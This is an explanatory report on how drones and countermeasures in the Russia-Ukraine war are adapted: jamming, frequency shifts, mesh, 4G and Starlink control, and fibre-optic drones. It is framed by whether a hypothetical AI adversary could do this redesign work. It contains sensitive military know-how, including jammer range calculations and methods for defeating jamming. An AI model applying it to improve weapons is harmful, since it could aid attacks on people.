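# Drone and Counter-Drone Adaptation: The Human Work Behind It and Whether AI Could Take It Over

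## How a weapon loses its effect and gets it back

Drones, aircraft without a crew on board, have become the main weapon at the front in Russia's war against Ukraine, which became a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army Research Centre study that draws on 38 interviews, attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to small drones. Both armies work constantly to make the other's drones useless. A countermeasure is anything that reduces the effect of an opponent's weapon, from a radio jammer to a net over a road. A good one can take away much of a new drone's value within weeks or months. Engineers and soldiers then change the drone until it works again. An adaptation cycle runs from a new weapon or defence, through the opponent's response, to the change that makes the weapon or defence effective again.

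The contest over Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, went through such a cycle in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, reconstructed the first half in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In November 2025 Russian units began mounting Starlink terminals on the Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of plywood and foam, with an average range of about 30 kilometres. The satellite link did not need a ground antenna within radio range, and Ukrainian jammers had little effect on it. By late January Russian pilots were steering drones into trucks, fuel tankers and a locomotive along the highway from Pokrovsk to Pavlohrad. The pilots put the distances from the front at 26 to more than 70 kilometres.

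Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, countered Russia's use of Starlink on drones by going to SpaceX, which cut off terminals moving faster than 75 kilometres an hour. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* describes this as a stopgap that relied on Russian drones flying faster than Ukrainian ones. A "white list" of registered terminals followed, and on 5 February Fedorov announced that Russian terminals no longer worked in Ukraine. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective. It expected Russia to find no adequate replacement for three to five years.

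Part of the effect came back much sooner. Russia already had modems that join drones into a mesh network, in which each drone passes signals to the next until they reach the pilot. It put them on the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran. *Дрони стають мережею* ("Drones Are Becoming a Network"; Herts, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Russian pilots could steer these drones live about 150 kilometres from the nearest ground control point. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes footage in which city streets grow larger as the drone closes in. But each relay can add delay to the video, so mesh control works better against a fixed target such as a fuel depot than against a moving truck, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

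Contests like this one raise two questions. Does a machine-heavy force, one whose fighting power comes mainly from uncrewed systems, stay effective only because people keep redesigning its machines? And could an AI adversary, a hypothetical AI system that uses force against people on its own behalf, do that work itself? People who study the risks of advanced AI care about the answers because an AI adversary would depend on human help if its machines needed people to keep redesigning them. Five contests from the war offer evidence on what the work involves and who does it: those over radio links, fibre-optic cables, satellite navigation, interceptor drones and machine vision.

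### The parts of a small attack drone

The most common attack drone at the front is the first-person view (FPV) drone, which is small and cheap and usually has four propellers. The pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's camera and uses a handheld controller to fly the drone, usually straight into the target. A radio signal carries the pilot's stick movements to the drone, where a small computer compares them with readings from motion sensors and adjusts the speed of each motor many times a second. A second radio signal carries the video back to the pilot. Together, the two signals make up the control link.

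This loop has to be fast. At 60 kilometres an hour a drone covers almost 17 metres a second, so a pilot whose video arrives half a second late is steering from a point about eight metres behind the drone. The pilot can still hit a parked vehicle but will often miss a moving one, which explains the weakness of mesh control.

Many FPV pilots find their way by landmarks and a map. Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres usually follow a programmed route and work out their position from satellite signals.

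| Part | What it does | How an opponent attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, with motors and battery | Carries everything else | Gunfire, nets, collision with another drone |
| Control link | Takes commands out and brings pictures back | Jamming, interception of the video, loss of a network the link relies on |
| Navigation | Gives the drone's position and course | Jamming or false satellite signals |
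| Camera | Shows the pilot the ground and the target | Smoke, darkness, camouflage, movement under fog |
| Warhead | Does the damage | Screens or cages that set it off too early |
| Pilot | Finds the target and makes the decisions | Search for the launch site, then a strike on it |

The attacker has to keep all of these parts working, so a defender needs to defeat only one. Some methods are crude and leave the drone itself untouched. Ukrainian drone commanders told Reuters (Hunder, 2026, *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*) that they had hit water tankers full of petrol and painted-up milk trucks full of diesel, which Russian drivers were trying to make unrecognisable on a screen. Other methods exploit the drone's own signals. One of Molloy's interviewees recalls that a soldier with a portable receiver on the right frequency could watch the video from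 an incoming drone and see where it was heading. Both armies also hunt each other's drone pilots, who take longer to replace than the aircraft.

### Seven steps from failure to fix

An adaptation cycle starts in combat, when drones that worked last week begin to miss, crash or lose their video feed. At this point the crew sees only a symptom. A blank screen may be caused by a new jammer, a hill in the way, a bad antenna or interference from the crew's own side.

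Telling these causes apart often depends on examining wreckage. In 2025 Ukrainian forces recovered a Geran with a civilian camera and a radio modem on board, which explained how a drone supposed to fly a fixed route could pick out a single locomotive. Russian developers evidently understand the value of such finds, because according to ISW, in January 2026 they added explosives to the Starlink-equipped Molniya to destroy the terminal if Ukrainian forces brought the drone down.

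Then somebody has to design an answer, which means choosing which part to change and how to change it. Ukraine targeted the Starlink terminals' permission to connect, though it could have tried to jam their signal or shoot down more Molniyas. Somebody also has to test whether the answer works outside the workshop, preferably at low cost. A pro-Kremlin blogger cited by ISW claimed that Russian developers tried mesh modems on the Gerbera, a smaller drone, before moving them to the Shahed.

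A good prototype can stall in production. By Molloy's figures, Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so a fix that one workshop can fit to fifty drones a week reaches very few of them. Production also makes the cycle depend on outside suppliers. Zayakin and Ryan X (2026), in *China's drone modem pipeline*, trace a mesh modem from a Gerbera drone to a Chinese company, Xingkai Tech. An investigator posing as a Russian military supplier found the company willing to sell.

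Distribution gets the fix to the units that need it, and retraining teaches crews to use it. Retraining can take more than a short briefing. A Ukrainian military observer quoted by ISW reported that Rubikon, Russia's leading drone organisation, had to learn through use that Molniya drones fitted with Starlink worked best at night and in large groups.

Real cycles skip steps or run them in parallel. The white list required no manufacturing, and Russia was already fitting mesh modems to Shaheds before it lost Starlink. Sometimes it is unclear whether a fix worked. In the autumn of 2025, fog blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones, and Russian columns that drones would normally have destroyed at once drove towards Pokrovsk, a Ukrainian pilot told the BBC in *Fog helps Russian forces push deeper into key Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk*. The journalist David Axe, in an article for CEPA,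 a Washington think tank, credits thermal cameras, which detect heat instead of light, with ending the Russian advantage. ISW's analysts instead attributed the Russian slowdown to less favourable weather and the end of a push to meet year-end deadlines, according to UNN's *Russian offensive in Ukraine slowed down*.

The fog itself clearly mattered. ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* cites a Ukrainian officer who said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into the city at a time in fog or rain, but at most ten in clear weather. But if the fog lifted, the old cameras would have started working again too, and nobody has separated the two effects.

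Some arithmetic shows what is at stake in the speed of these steps. Suppose the opponent needs *U* weeks to answer each new version of a drone, and redesign takes *T* weeks from the first failures to the fix. If a countermeasure removes a share *d* of the drone's effect, the average effect over time is

1 − *d* × *T* / (*T* + *U*).

If an opponent needs eight weeks to counter a drone and the redesign takes four, a countermeasure that stops the drone completely (*d* = 1) leaves an average of two thirds of its effect. Cutting the redesign to two weeks raises this to four fifths. Without redesign, the average falls towards zero. If *d* is 0.3, roughly the loss after the Starlink block, a force that never redesigned anything would still keep 70 per cent of its effect, at least until the next countermeasure arrived. A machine-heavy force without redesign could therefore collapse or only weaken,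 depending on how much each countermeasure removes and whether the losses accumulate.

### Settings, software, hardware and tactics

Four kinds of change can restore a jammed control link, and each requires something different. The crew can change a setting by switching to another channel that the radio already offers. Programmers can change the software so that the same radio jumps between channels. If the jammer covers every frequency the radio can use, the drone needs new hardware, namely a different radio. Or the crew can leave the drone alone and change tactics by destroying the jammer.

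A setting is the quickest thing to change, provided that someone knows the right value and has access to it. Access was the only obstacle for Ukraine in October 2026, when its military Starlink terminals began to lose their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The limit came from the American side, reportedly from Musk, and it hampered the fast interceptor drones that Ukraine sends against jet-powered Shaheds. According to ISW figures in NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026), the share of jet drones that Ukraine intercepted fell from 77 to about 74 per cent between 14 and 24 October, though the drop could be partly chance. No Ukrainian workshop could reverse the setting, and the problem ended only when the old speeds were restored.

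Changing software takes people who can read and alter the code, time for test flights, and a way to load the new version onto thousands of machines. After that, each copy costs almost nothing. Changing hardware is slower because every drone needs the new part. For a thermal camera, a factory has to produce it in quantity and somebody has to mount one on each drone.

Tactics can change within a day. By July 2026 Russia had set up jammers that could each disturb Starlink over about 20 square kilometres, and Ukraine had detected around ten. A Ukrainian regiment helped strike two of them, one within hours of its detection. "As soon as we struck that installation, our Starlink-equipped (drones) flew without problems," a crew commander told Hunder. Video of one attack showed six large boxes like trailers. Russia responded by making the jammers harder to find. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser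 and electronic-warfare specialist, describes the camouflage in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* (Mukhina, 2026) and says that Russia is fielding more of the systems. A week later Ukraine reported another hit (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast*).

The pattern is older than drones. In 1940 German bombers followed radio beams to find British cities at night, and when British scientists learned to jam the first system, German crews switched to a more precise one. British jammers failed against it over Coventry that November partly because they sent the wrong audio tone, a mistake the British discovered from a receiver in a crashed bomber. By early 1941 they were disrupting a third system as well.

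### What counts as redesign work

Redesign work means finding out why a system has stopped working, changing it, and then testing, producing and distributing the fix. It doesn't include contact with the enemy, which is part of the fighting, or retraining, which prepares crews to fight with the redesigned system.

Flying a drone uses its existing design, repair returns a broken drone to its earlier condition, and replacement supplies another of the same type. None of these removes the cause of the failure, so a repaired or new drone will lose its video feed over the same jammer.

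However, a force can make up for some of the lost effect by building and launching more drones. According to Molloy, Ukraine intercepted 92 per cent of Shahed-type drones in May 2026, so eight in every hundred got through. If Russia launched twice as many and the interception rate stayed the same, twice as many would get through with no change to the design. A force with large factories can therefore put off redesign for a while, but at a rising cost.

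Operating and redesigning drones are different tasks, but the same people often do both. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the Kyiv Independent that the Azov unit, a fighting formation, had added Starlink to its Hornet strike drones on its own initiative, which gave them more range and better resistance to jamming. The manufacturer welcomed the change. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that in most Ukrainian units the people who operate the drones also help modify them, with their own repair shops and stocks of parts. Successful changes spread more through personal contacts, messaging groups and volunteers than through official channels. A count of engineers on company payrolls would miss much of this work.

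## Radio-controlled drones against jamming

In late 2022, Ukrainian crews near Donetsk could fly the Mavic, a small Chinese camera drone, almost undisturbed. Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi remembers one that scouted and dropped munitions for six months. In January 2023 his unit moved to Huliaipole in the Zaporizhzhia region, where it encountered Russian jamming, which blocks a radio signal by transmitting a stronger one. Within two weeks, three Mavics were lost or out of action and a larger drone had crashed in a snowfield. Shutyi later commanded an electronic warfare company, whose soldiers use radio energy to detect, disrupt or deceive the enemy's electronics. Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* retells his account of one brigade's part in the contest over drone control links up to 2025.

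### Two bands and the first jammers

In 2023, FPV drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second) bands, according to Molloy. European and American rules leave these bands open to unlicensed equipment, so pilots could buy hobby radios that already worked on them, and the other side knew which frequencies to jam.

Ukraine's infantry were slow to want jammers. When Shutyi's brigade received its first ones around September 2023, infantry commanders saw no use for them and passed them on to the reconnaissance platoons. In December, eleven Russian FPV drones struck one position in one day, and commanders began signing requests for jammers without reading them. The brigade set up an electronic warfare platoon, and within a month Shutyi was leading a full company. By early 2024, drivers were telling him about Russian drones that fell in front of their pickups. The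 countermeasure was new hardware, which manufacturers supplied and soldiers mounted on vehicles. Once commanders wanted it, the brigade needed only a few months to put it to use.

### Why a wider jammer reaches less far

The Ukrainian Week explains jamming with a building site where an intruder with a megaphone drowns out the workers' voices. In its example, a pilot's transmitter has 5 watts and the jammer 50. Power alone doesn't settle the matter, though, because the pilot and the jammer are rarely the same distance from the drone. In open space a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. The strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal, measured at the drone, is therefore

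(jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)².

A radio link's signal occupies a slice of spectrum, and the width of that slice is its bandwidth. Any noise the jammer puts outside the slice is largely wasted.

Suppose a pilot 5 kilometres from the drone has a 1-watt transmitter and a link 1 MHz wide, and the enemy has a 50-watt jammer with an equal antenna. The distance from the drone at which the jammer's signal is as strong as the pilot's depends on how much spectrum the jammer covers.

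| Spectrum the jammer covers | Jammer power inside the link | Distance from jammer at which the signals are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 50 W | about 35 km |
| 100 MHz | 0.5 W | about 3.5 km |
| 900 MHz | 0.06 W | about 1.2 km |

To match the pilot's signal at 35 kilometres across all 900 MHz, the jammer would need 45 kilowatts.

Equal strength is only a rough guide to when jamming works. A slow, robust digital command link can get through noise stronger than itself, while analogue video becomes unwatchable well before the noise is as strong as the signal. The ratio of noise to signal also rises quickly as the drone approaches the jammer. At 200 metres from the jammer in the example, even noise spread over 900 MHz arrives about 35 times as strong as the pilot's commands. A weak jammer on the roof of a truck can therefore protect the truck, but the protection isn't certain, because a drone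 at 60 kilometres an hour covers those 200 metres in 12 seconds and may keep going after it loses the link.

Video travels the other way, from the drone to the pilot, so the jammer has to overpower it at the pilot's receiver. When the drone is right above a jammer at the target, both are equally far from the pilot. Distance then gives neither signal an advantage, so the jammer has to transmit more power than the drone within the video channel.

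Trench jammers that transmit in all directions typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). This is much less than the 1.2 kilometres in the table, partly because the formula leaves out hills, trees and buildings, which can block either signal, and the fact that real antennas work better in some directions than others. A jammer with a directional antenna can reach several kilometres, but its crew has to know where the drone is. Some crews lose most of their jammer's range by placing the antenna badly. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi of the Ukrainian jammer maker Piranha Tech described to the newspaper antennas placed in metal boxes, which made the jammer useless, and others placed under nets that blocked much of the signal.

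Pilots can improve the ratio from their end too. One of Molloy's interviewees extended the range of an off-the-shelf Mavic from 3 to 15 kilometres with better antennas and signal boosters, provided there was no jamming. Pilots can also use an airborne relay, which *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (Al-Kamali, Chan and colleagues, 2026) surveys mainly as a way around obstacles. Against the jammer in the example, a 1-watt relay flying 1 kilometre from the attack drone would deliver a signal 25 times as strong as the pilot's transmitter 5 kilometres away. The jammer would have to be five times closer to offset that gain.

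### The move to other bands

The jammers' success in early 2024 lasted a few months. By spring, Russian FPV drones were flying on frequencies from 750 to 1,050 MHz, and a jammer with a single 900 MHz module no longer stopped enough of them. Shutyi's company needed jammers with four or five modules by summer and seven by autumn. Infantry could barely carry a jammer that size. On a pickup, seven 50-watt modules drew more power than the vehicle's generator could supply, so crews added large battery packs.

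Molloy reports that the frequency range used by FPV drones widened to roughly 300 to 1,200 MHz between 2024 and 2025, and concludes that Ukraine never had enough jammers along the front to cover it. Some larger Russian drones use frequencies far outside that range. Armada International's *Band on the Run* puts the full span for Russian military drones at 200 MHz to 12 gigahertz (GHz), or 12,000 MHz.

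Moving to a new frequency was often easier for the drone's makers than for the defenders. Istek, the call sign of the officer who leads electronic warfare in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda that after a drone his unit couldn't jam had hit it, the soldiers examined the drone's radio chip and found that it supported everything from 300 to 1,100 MHz. Russian drones at the time might be using 700 or 900 MHz, but an update to the radio's built-in software could put them anywhere in that range. Istek's unit therefore orders jammers for frequencies the Russians have yet to use. It orders them in batches and can't get all it needs at once.

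A firmware update costs almost nothing per drone, while each additional band requires the defender to add a module, an antenna and electricity at every position. But a big change in frequency usually means changing the drone's antenna as well, because an antenna works best at a length that suits the frequency. A simple one is about 8 centimetres long for 900 MHz and about 25 for 300 MHz. In the article *Fighting flight*, Andrey Liscovich of the Ukraine Defence Fund, which supplies non-lethal aid, calls the shift down to 300 MHz the main race of the previous year and says it made off-the-shelf parts harder to find.

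A force can also protect its drones from jamming by spreading them across many bands. In 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, reported that in one sector 20 per cent of Russian drones flew between 400 and 490 MHz, 30 per cent between 720 and 1,020 MHz, and 50 per cent between 2.1 and 2.3 GHz. A jammer covering only the conventional middle band would have missed 70 per cent of them. The proportions differed elsewhere, so one brigade's list of frequencies could be of little use to another.

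The available estimates suggest that a change of band helped for a few months. A Ukrainian major quoted in *Fighting flight* says that either drones or electronic warfare changed significantly every eight to twelve weeks. Ferguson, a filmmaker, estimated in a June 2025 opinion piece on drone warfare that a new drone stays useful for two to six months. Shutyi's seasonal count of modules fits both estimates. None of these figures comes from a systematic record of losses, so they give the order of magnitude at best.

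Russia later repeated the move with the mesh modems on its long-range drones. The modems first used a single range, 1,300 to 1,500 MHz. In November 2025 Beskrestnov showed modems for other bands from captured Shaheds, as Haladei reported in *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (2025). UNN reported that by June 2026 the main ranges were 1,300 to 1,500 and 3,200 to 3,400 MHz, and that Ukrainian specialists had just found a modem between 3,900 and 4,100 MHz. They had already recorded four other ranges. In this case a change of band required new hardware, but the Russian side could leave the engineering to the Chinese manufacturers, which build the modems for whichever range the customer orders.

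### Digital video and frequency hopping

Most analogue video links stay on one main frequency, and the picture's brightness and colour directly shape the radio wave. Because the signal is unencrypted and uses the same format as old television equipment, soldiers can watch an incoming drone's video on a portable receiver. Ukrainian troops carry a detector called Chuika that searches for such signals.

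A digital link sends the picture as a stream of numbers. The transmitter can encrypt the numbers so that an eavesdropper recovers only noise, and add spare data so the receiver can repair small gaps. The link can also use frequency hopping, in which both ends switch rapidly among many frequencies in an order only they know. Analogue video gets snowy as the signal fades but often remains usable, while a digital picture tends to freeze.

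Hopping counters a jammer by increasing the bandwidth term in the formula. Suppose the 1 MHz link from the example hops over 100 MHz. A jammer that sits on one channel disrupts about one hop in a hundred, and the spare data can usually make up for that. To hit every hop, the jammer can cover the whole 100 MHz, but this cuts the distance of equal strength from 35 to 3.5 kilometres. It can also try to detect each hop and retune before the next one, which requires very fast electronics. A jammer that is close enough can still overpower all the channels at once.

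FPV makers needed new hardware for this step, since an update can't make an analogue video transmitter digital. The pilot's receiver and goggles had to change as well. One of Molloy's interviewees recalls that the circuit boards, software and frequencies had all changed within one year of FPV use. Once a drone has a frequency-hopping radio, adding frequencies within the radio's range takes only a software change. Some drones now change frequency on their own when they detect jamming.

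Companies outside both armies did much of this engineering. One is DJI, the Chinese maker of the Mavic, which sells to civilians worldwide. Shutyi says that its Mavic 4 Pro and Matrice 4T operate on three bands, at 2.4, 5.2 and 5.8 GHz, and that his company's equipment couldn't suppress them when they appeared at the front in 2025. He suspects a firmware change could open more bands.

Pilots have found ways past jammers without modifying their drones. Another of Molloy's interviewees describes a Russian system called Shtora that jams for 15 seconds, pauses and starts again. Ukrainian pilots noticed the pattern and now fly during the pauses.

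### More power or better aim

Makers of jammers responded partly by raising the power. Molloy reports that a 20-watt module could be effective in 2022 and 2023, but that by 2026 anything below about 50 watts per channel was often not worth fielding. One manufacturer she interviewed sells 15 or 16 models at around 100 watts per channel, which together cover 100 MHz to 6 or 7 GHz. In the formula, raising the power from 20 to 50 watts increases the distance of equal strength by less than 60 per cent, while the batteries or generators have to deliver two and a half times as much power.

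Aiming the power at the right frequency extends a jammer's range far more. A jammer that first finds the drone's 1 MHz channel and then transmits only there reaches 30 times as far as one that spreads the same power over 900 MHz. It is also less likely to bring down friendly drones, a common accident with broadband jammers. Oleh Donets of Brave1, a Ukrainian state body that supports defence technology, calls this shift from broadband to "point jamming" the most promising direction. Point jamming needs receivers that detect and identify the drone in time, which is much harder when the drone's radio link hops between frequencies.

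Kvertus, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has designed such a system, called Atlas, which lets one operator control thousands of jammers over a network. Kvertus estimates that a dense line along the 1,300-kilometre front would need 6,000 jammers and 300 detection stations and cost about $120 million. By August 2025, it had raised a tenth of that. The director of Infozakhyst, a competing firm, argued that the army should connect the equipment it already has, because no single company could replace a system so large and varied.

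People in the field disagree about whether jamming is becoming less effective. Shutyi thinks it is, and expects jammers to end up like helmets, which sometimes save a life but guarantee nothing. Khrapchynskyi, whose company sells jammers, blames the problems on their small number and slow deployment. Both may be right, since Shutyi's pessimism rests largely on fibre-optic drones, which have no radio link to jam, while Khrapchynskyi is talking mainly about radio-controlled ones. Training is a problem in either case. Oleksii Dubynka, a consultant to the Come Back Alive Foundation, which buys equipment for Ukrainian troops, told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers misuse most jammers or disrupt their own side with them. Khrapchynskyi says a soldier can learn to use one in six days, but that the army has no way to train enough people.

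### Control through mobile phone networks

A pilot can also avoid the contest over radio bands by controlling the drone through someone else's mobile network. In April 2025 reports appeared of Russian FPV drones being controlled from hundreds of kilometres away, much too far for an ordinary radio link. Just identifying the method took about four months. In August Ukrainian specialists found SIM cards and 4G modems in the wreckage, according to TURDEF's *Russia Deploys LTE-Controlled FPV Drones in Ukraine* (LTE is the technical name for 4G). By October Russian forces were flying a modified Molniya the same way, Beskrestnov told Khomenko in *Russia Now Controls FPV Drones via 4G to Evade Ukraine's Jamming Systems*.

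The drone connects to the nearest phone mast like any other mobile device, and commands and video travel over the internet. The pilot's distance no longer matters for the radio link, because the drone communicates by radio with the mast instead. The drone's traffic is hard to pick out among that of millions of phones. Ukraine could jam the phone frequencies, but that would cut off its own civilians and emergency services. The method works only where the network has coverage, so it suits attacks on towns and roads behind the front.

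The Russian developers made this hardware change cheaply with consumer parts, but getting mobile connections took more organising. According to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026), the Molfar Institute, a Ukrainian investigative group, found that Russia had tested the technique in Kazakhstan and Türkiye and was collecting SIM cards from European operators. ISW cites Russian claims that drones carrying smaller FPV drones to Zaporizhzhia used Ukrainian SIM cards.

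The obvious countermeasure is software that phone companies, not soldiers with jammers, would have to run. In February 2026, James, an American network engineer who runs a laboratory for a Ukrainian battalion, told Euromaidan Press that operators could automatically trace suspicious modems by their serial numbers as they move across the country. He blamed the companies for not doing so. This is one engineer's view, and he may underrate the difficulty of telling a drone's modem from a device carried by a train passenger.

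### Starlink and the white list

Satellite internet offered Russia coverage over almost all of Ukraine. A Starlink terminal forms a narrow beam towards a satellite overhead and is much less sensitive to signals from other directions. A jammer on the ground below the drone is therefore at a large disadvantage, which the simple formula doesn't show because it assumes equal antennas.

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports from 2024 described Russian troops using terminals for internet access and to relay drone video. The terminals reportedly came through third countries and were registered to front men. Attempts to mount them on drones also date back to at least 2024. Kostyantyn Kryvolap, a former test engineer at the aircraft maker Antonov, told Euromaidan Press that the early experiments weren't very successful and that large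 numbers appeared only in January 2026. Getting the hardware from experiment to mass use thus took more than a year, even though Russia could buy the main component ready-made.

Beskrestnov recorded the first Starlink-equipped BM-35, a one-way attack drone larger than the Molniya, on 15 January and put its extended range at up to 500 kilometres. These drones were over Kyiv on 26 January, and according to the timeline in DroneXL (2026), Fedorov contacted SpaceX that day. A strike on a passenger train in the Kharkiv region followed on 27 January. The trade site credits the strike with setting off the shutdown, but it can only have added urgency, because Fedorov had already contacted SpaceX. The speed limit took effect on 31 January, and the white list completed the block five days later.

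The block came ten days after the request, which is fast for a measure that covered a whole country. SpaceX changed settings in its own network, so nobody had to work on a jammer or a drone. The clerical work of collecting data on Ukraine's own terminals was slower. Ukraine had around 30,000 in use, by Kryvolap's estimate, and units had bought many of them with their own money. "Half the stuff is off the books," one soldier told Euromaidan Press. Beskrestnov wrote that earlier attempts to collect the data had failed because soldiers feared losing their connection if they told their commanders what they had. He also apologised to Ukrainian units that the emergency speed limit had affected.

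The block disrupted Russian troops' ordinary communications as well as their drones, because they had used the terminals for both. A source in Ukraine's General Staff described fewer Russian attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). ISW reports that a brigade spokesperson in the Zaporizhzhia sector also saw fewer assaults and FPV flights. Both sources had reason to present the measure as a success. ISW also reports that Rubikon, the Russian drone organisation, stopped giving locations for the strikes in its videos after 4 February, which suggests that it could no longer show off hits far behind the front. Russia made up for some of the loss with other weapons. A military spokesman said on 17 February that FPV strikes in southern Ukraine had fallen but glide bomb attacks had increased.

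The commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink. Mesh modems filled part of the gap, but the closest substitute is Rassvet, Russia's own network of low-orbit communications satellites. *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that by October Russia was already using Rassvet to steer some drones over the front, although analysts described the network as small, slow to launch and partly broken. In November, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using it for military communications over Ukraine, according to *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026). The commander was therefore roughly right about a first replacement. However, *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*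 (Gutterman) explains that problems with the satellites and a shortage of ground terminals could delay a full replacement for years.

*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that a speed limit on Ukraine's military terminals lasted for more than a month that autumn. The limit showed Ukraine why Russia was building its own network. A force that borrows a network immediately benefits from years of other people's engineering, but the owner can cut off access by changing the settings. Rassvet would free Russia from that risk, but it requires satellites, rockets and terminals, which workshops near the front can't improvise.

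## Fibre-optic drones, nets and shotguns

Phone masts and satellites can carry a drone's signals around the enemy's jammers, but the drone still has a radio link that somebody can block or switch off. A fibre-optic drone has no radio link. As it flies, it unwinds a glass fibre, about as thin as a hair, from an onboard spool. The pilot's commands and the camera's picture travel through the fibre as light.

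### Why a jammer can't reach the link

A jammer works by sending radio noise into the receiver's antenna. A fibre-optic link has no antenna at either end, and radio waves don't interfere with the light inside the fibre, so making the jammer stronger or moving it closer doesn't help.

The cable also lets a pilot fly the drone without a clear line of sight to it. One of Molloy's interviewees describes steering fibre-optic drones along hallways and down stairs into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal. But a Ukrainian brigade spokesperson said in October 2024 that fibre-optic drones did poorly in dense towns. Both accounts could be right, since a cable that follows a drone through one building may still snag when it stretches over several streets.

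Neither a fibre-optic drone nor its pilot transmits radio signals, so radio detectors can't warn troops of the drone or help them locate the pilot. The drone also uses little power on the ground, which makes it suitable for ambushes. In early 2026, Ukrainian military sources cited by ISW reported that Russian forces were leaving such "sleeper drones" along supply lines near Kostiantynivka and activating them when a target approached.

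### Weight, snags and dirty connectors

The main drawback of a fibre-optic link is its weight. Ordinary telecommunications fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick with its coating and weighs about 67 grams per kilometre. The spool's casing adds more weight.

| Cable length | Weight of the fibre alone | Where that length appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.7 kg | Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia region, October 2024 |
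| 25 km | 1.7 kg | Upper end of the typical range for both armies, January 2026 |
| 50 km | 3.4 kg | Upper end of the ranges reported later, by mid-2026 |
| 65 km | 4.4 kg | Reported Russian attempts to reach supply hubs, by mid-2026 |
| 100 km | 6.7 kg | Chinese reels on sale in Russia, November 2026 |

The three middle ranges come from Molloy. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (Safronov, 2026) identifies Jiangxi Guangbo Optoelectronic Technology as the seller of the longest reels. A reel on sale doesn't prove that any drone has flown 100 kilometres on it. An FPV warhead typically weighs one or two kilograms. 25 kilometres of fibre weighs about as much, and 100 kilometres weighs more than most small quadcopters could lift along with a warhead.

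Fixed-wing drones are one way around this limit because they need less power to carry the same load. On 19 November 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russia had stepped up its use of cable-controlled Molniya drones in several sectors, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Russian forces had thus controlled this cheap airframe over the phone network, Starlink and cable in little more than a year.

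The drone carries the spool and lays the fibre down behind it instead of dragging it along, so the drone gets lighter as it flies. The fibre can still snag when the drone turns or passes between trees. One of Molloy's interviewees recalls that drones attacking Ukrainian positions in the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region had to fly much more slowly because of this, which made them easier to see and shoot.

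The cable also brings new maintenance work. A dirty connector can cut off the pilot's video or controls. The Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism, published an account of a Ukrainian technician called Moderator who used a microscope to show soldiers what happens to connectors that aren't cleaned. They learned gradually, and he still gets calls at five in the morning from crews whose drones won't fly.

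Engineers also use the hollow core of the spool. A technician in central Ukraine told Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (*Speed and Risk*, 2026) that his workshop puts electronics there, while the Russians fill it with explosives. The fibre wound around the core dampens the fragments from the blast.

### A copy in a week, mass production in years

Ukrainians had the idea of fibre-optic drones before Russia used them. An interviewee from a Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that the company built its first one in 2022, when a spool with 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, the cable for a 10-kilometre flight would have cost $20,000, many times more than the drone. Fibre-optic drones were also less necessary while some crews still met little jamming.

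On 7 March 2024 Beskrestnov documented the first Russian FPV drone controlled through an optical fibre. Molloy reports that Ukrainians replicated it a week later. That is very fast, but the week covers only the first steps of the cycle, from finding the new weapon to building one that works. Anyone who could buy the parts could build the drone, and at least one Ukrainian company had already solved the problem.

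Quantity took much longer because it depended on the fibre. Ukrainian manufacturers, like Russian ones, bought spools from China and rewound the fibre domestically. The same interviewee said that production scaled up from zero only in 2024 and 2025, and that turning raw materials into an unbroken strand of 30 to 50 kilometres takes a capable production line. A drone workshop can print a bracket or solder a new radio, but it can't improvise such a line. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026, two and a half years after the copy, fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The figure covers one force and may not hold for the rest of the army.

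Russia had supply problems too. ISW describes a Russian effort to build more fibre-optic drones for use against Ukraine's heavy bomber drones, some of which carry jammers against interceptor drones. One Russian military blogger praised the results, but another complained that the troops didn't have enough fibre-optic drones.

### Shotguns, cut cables and the search for pilots

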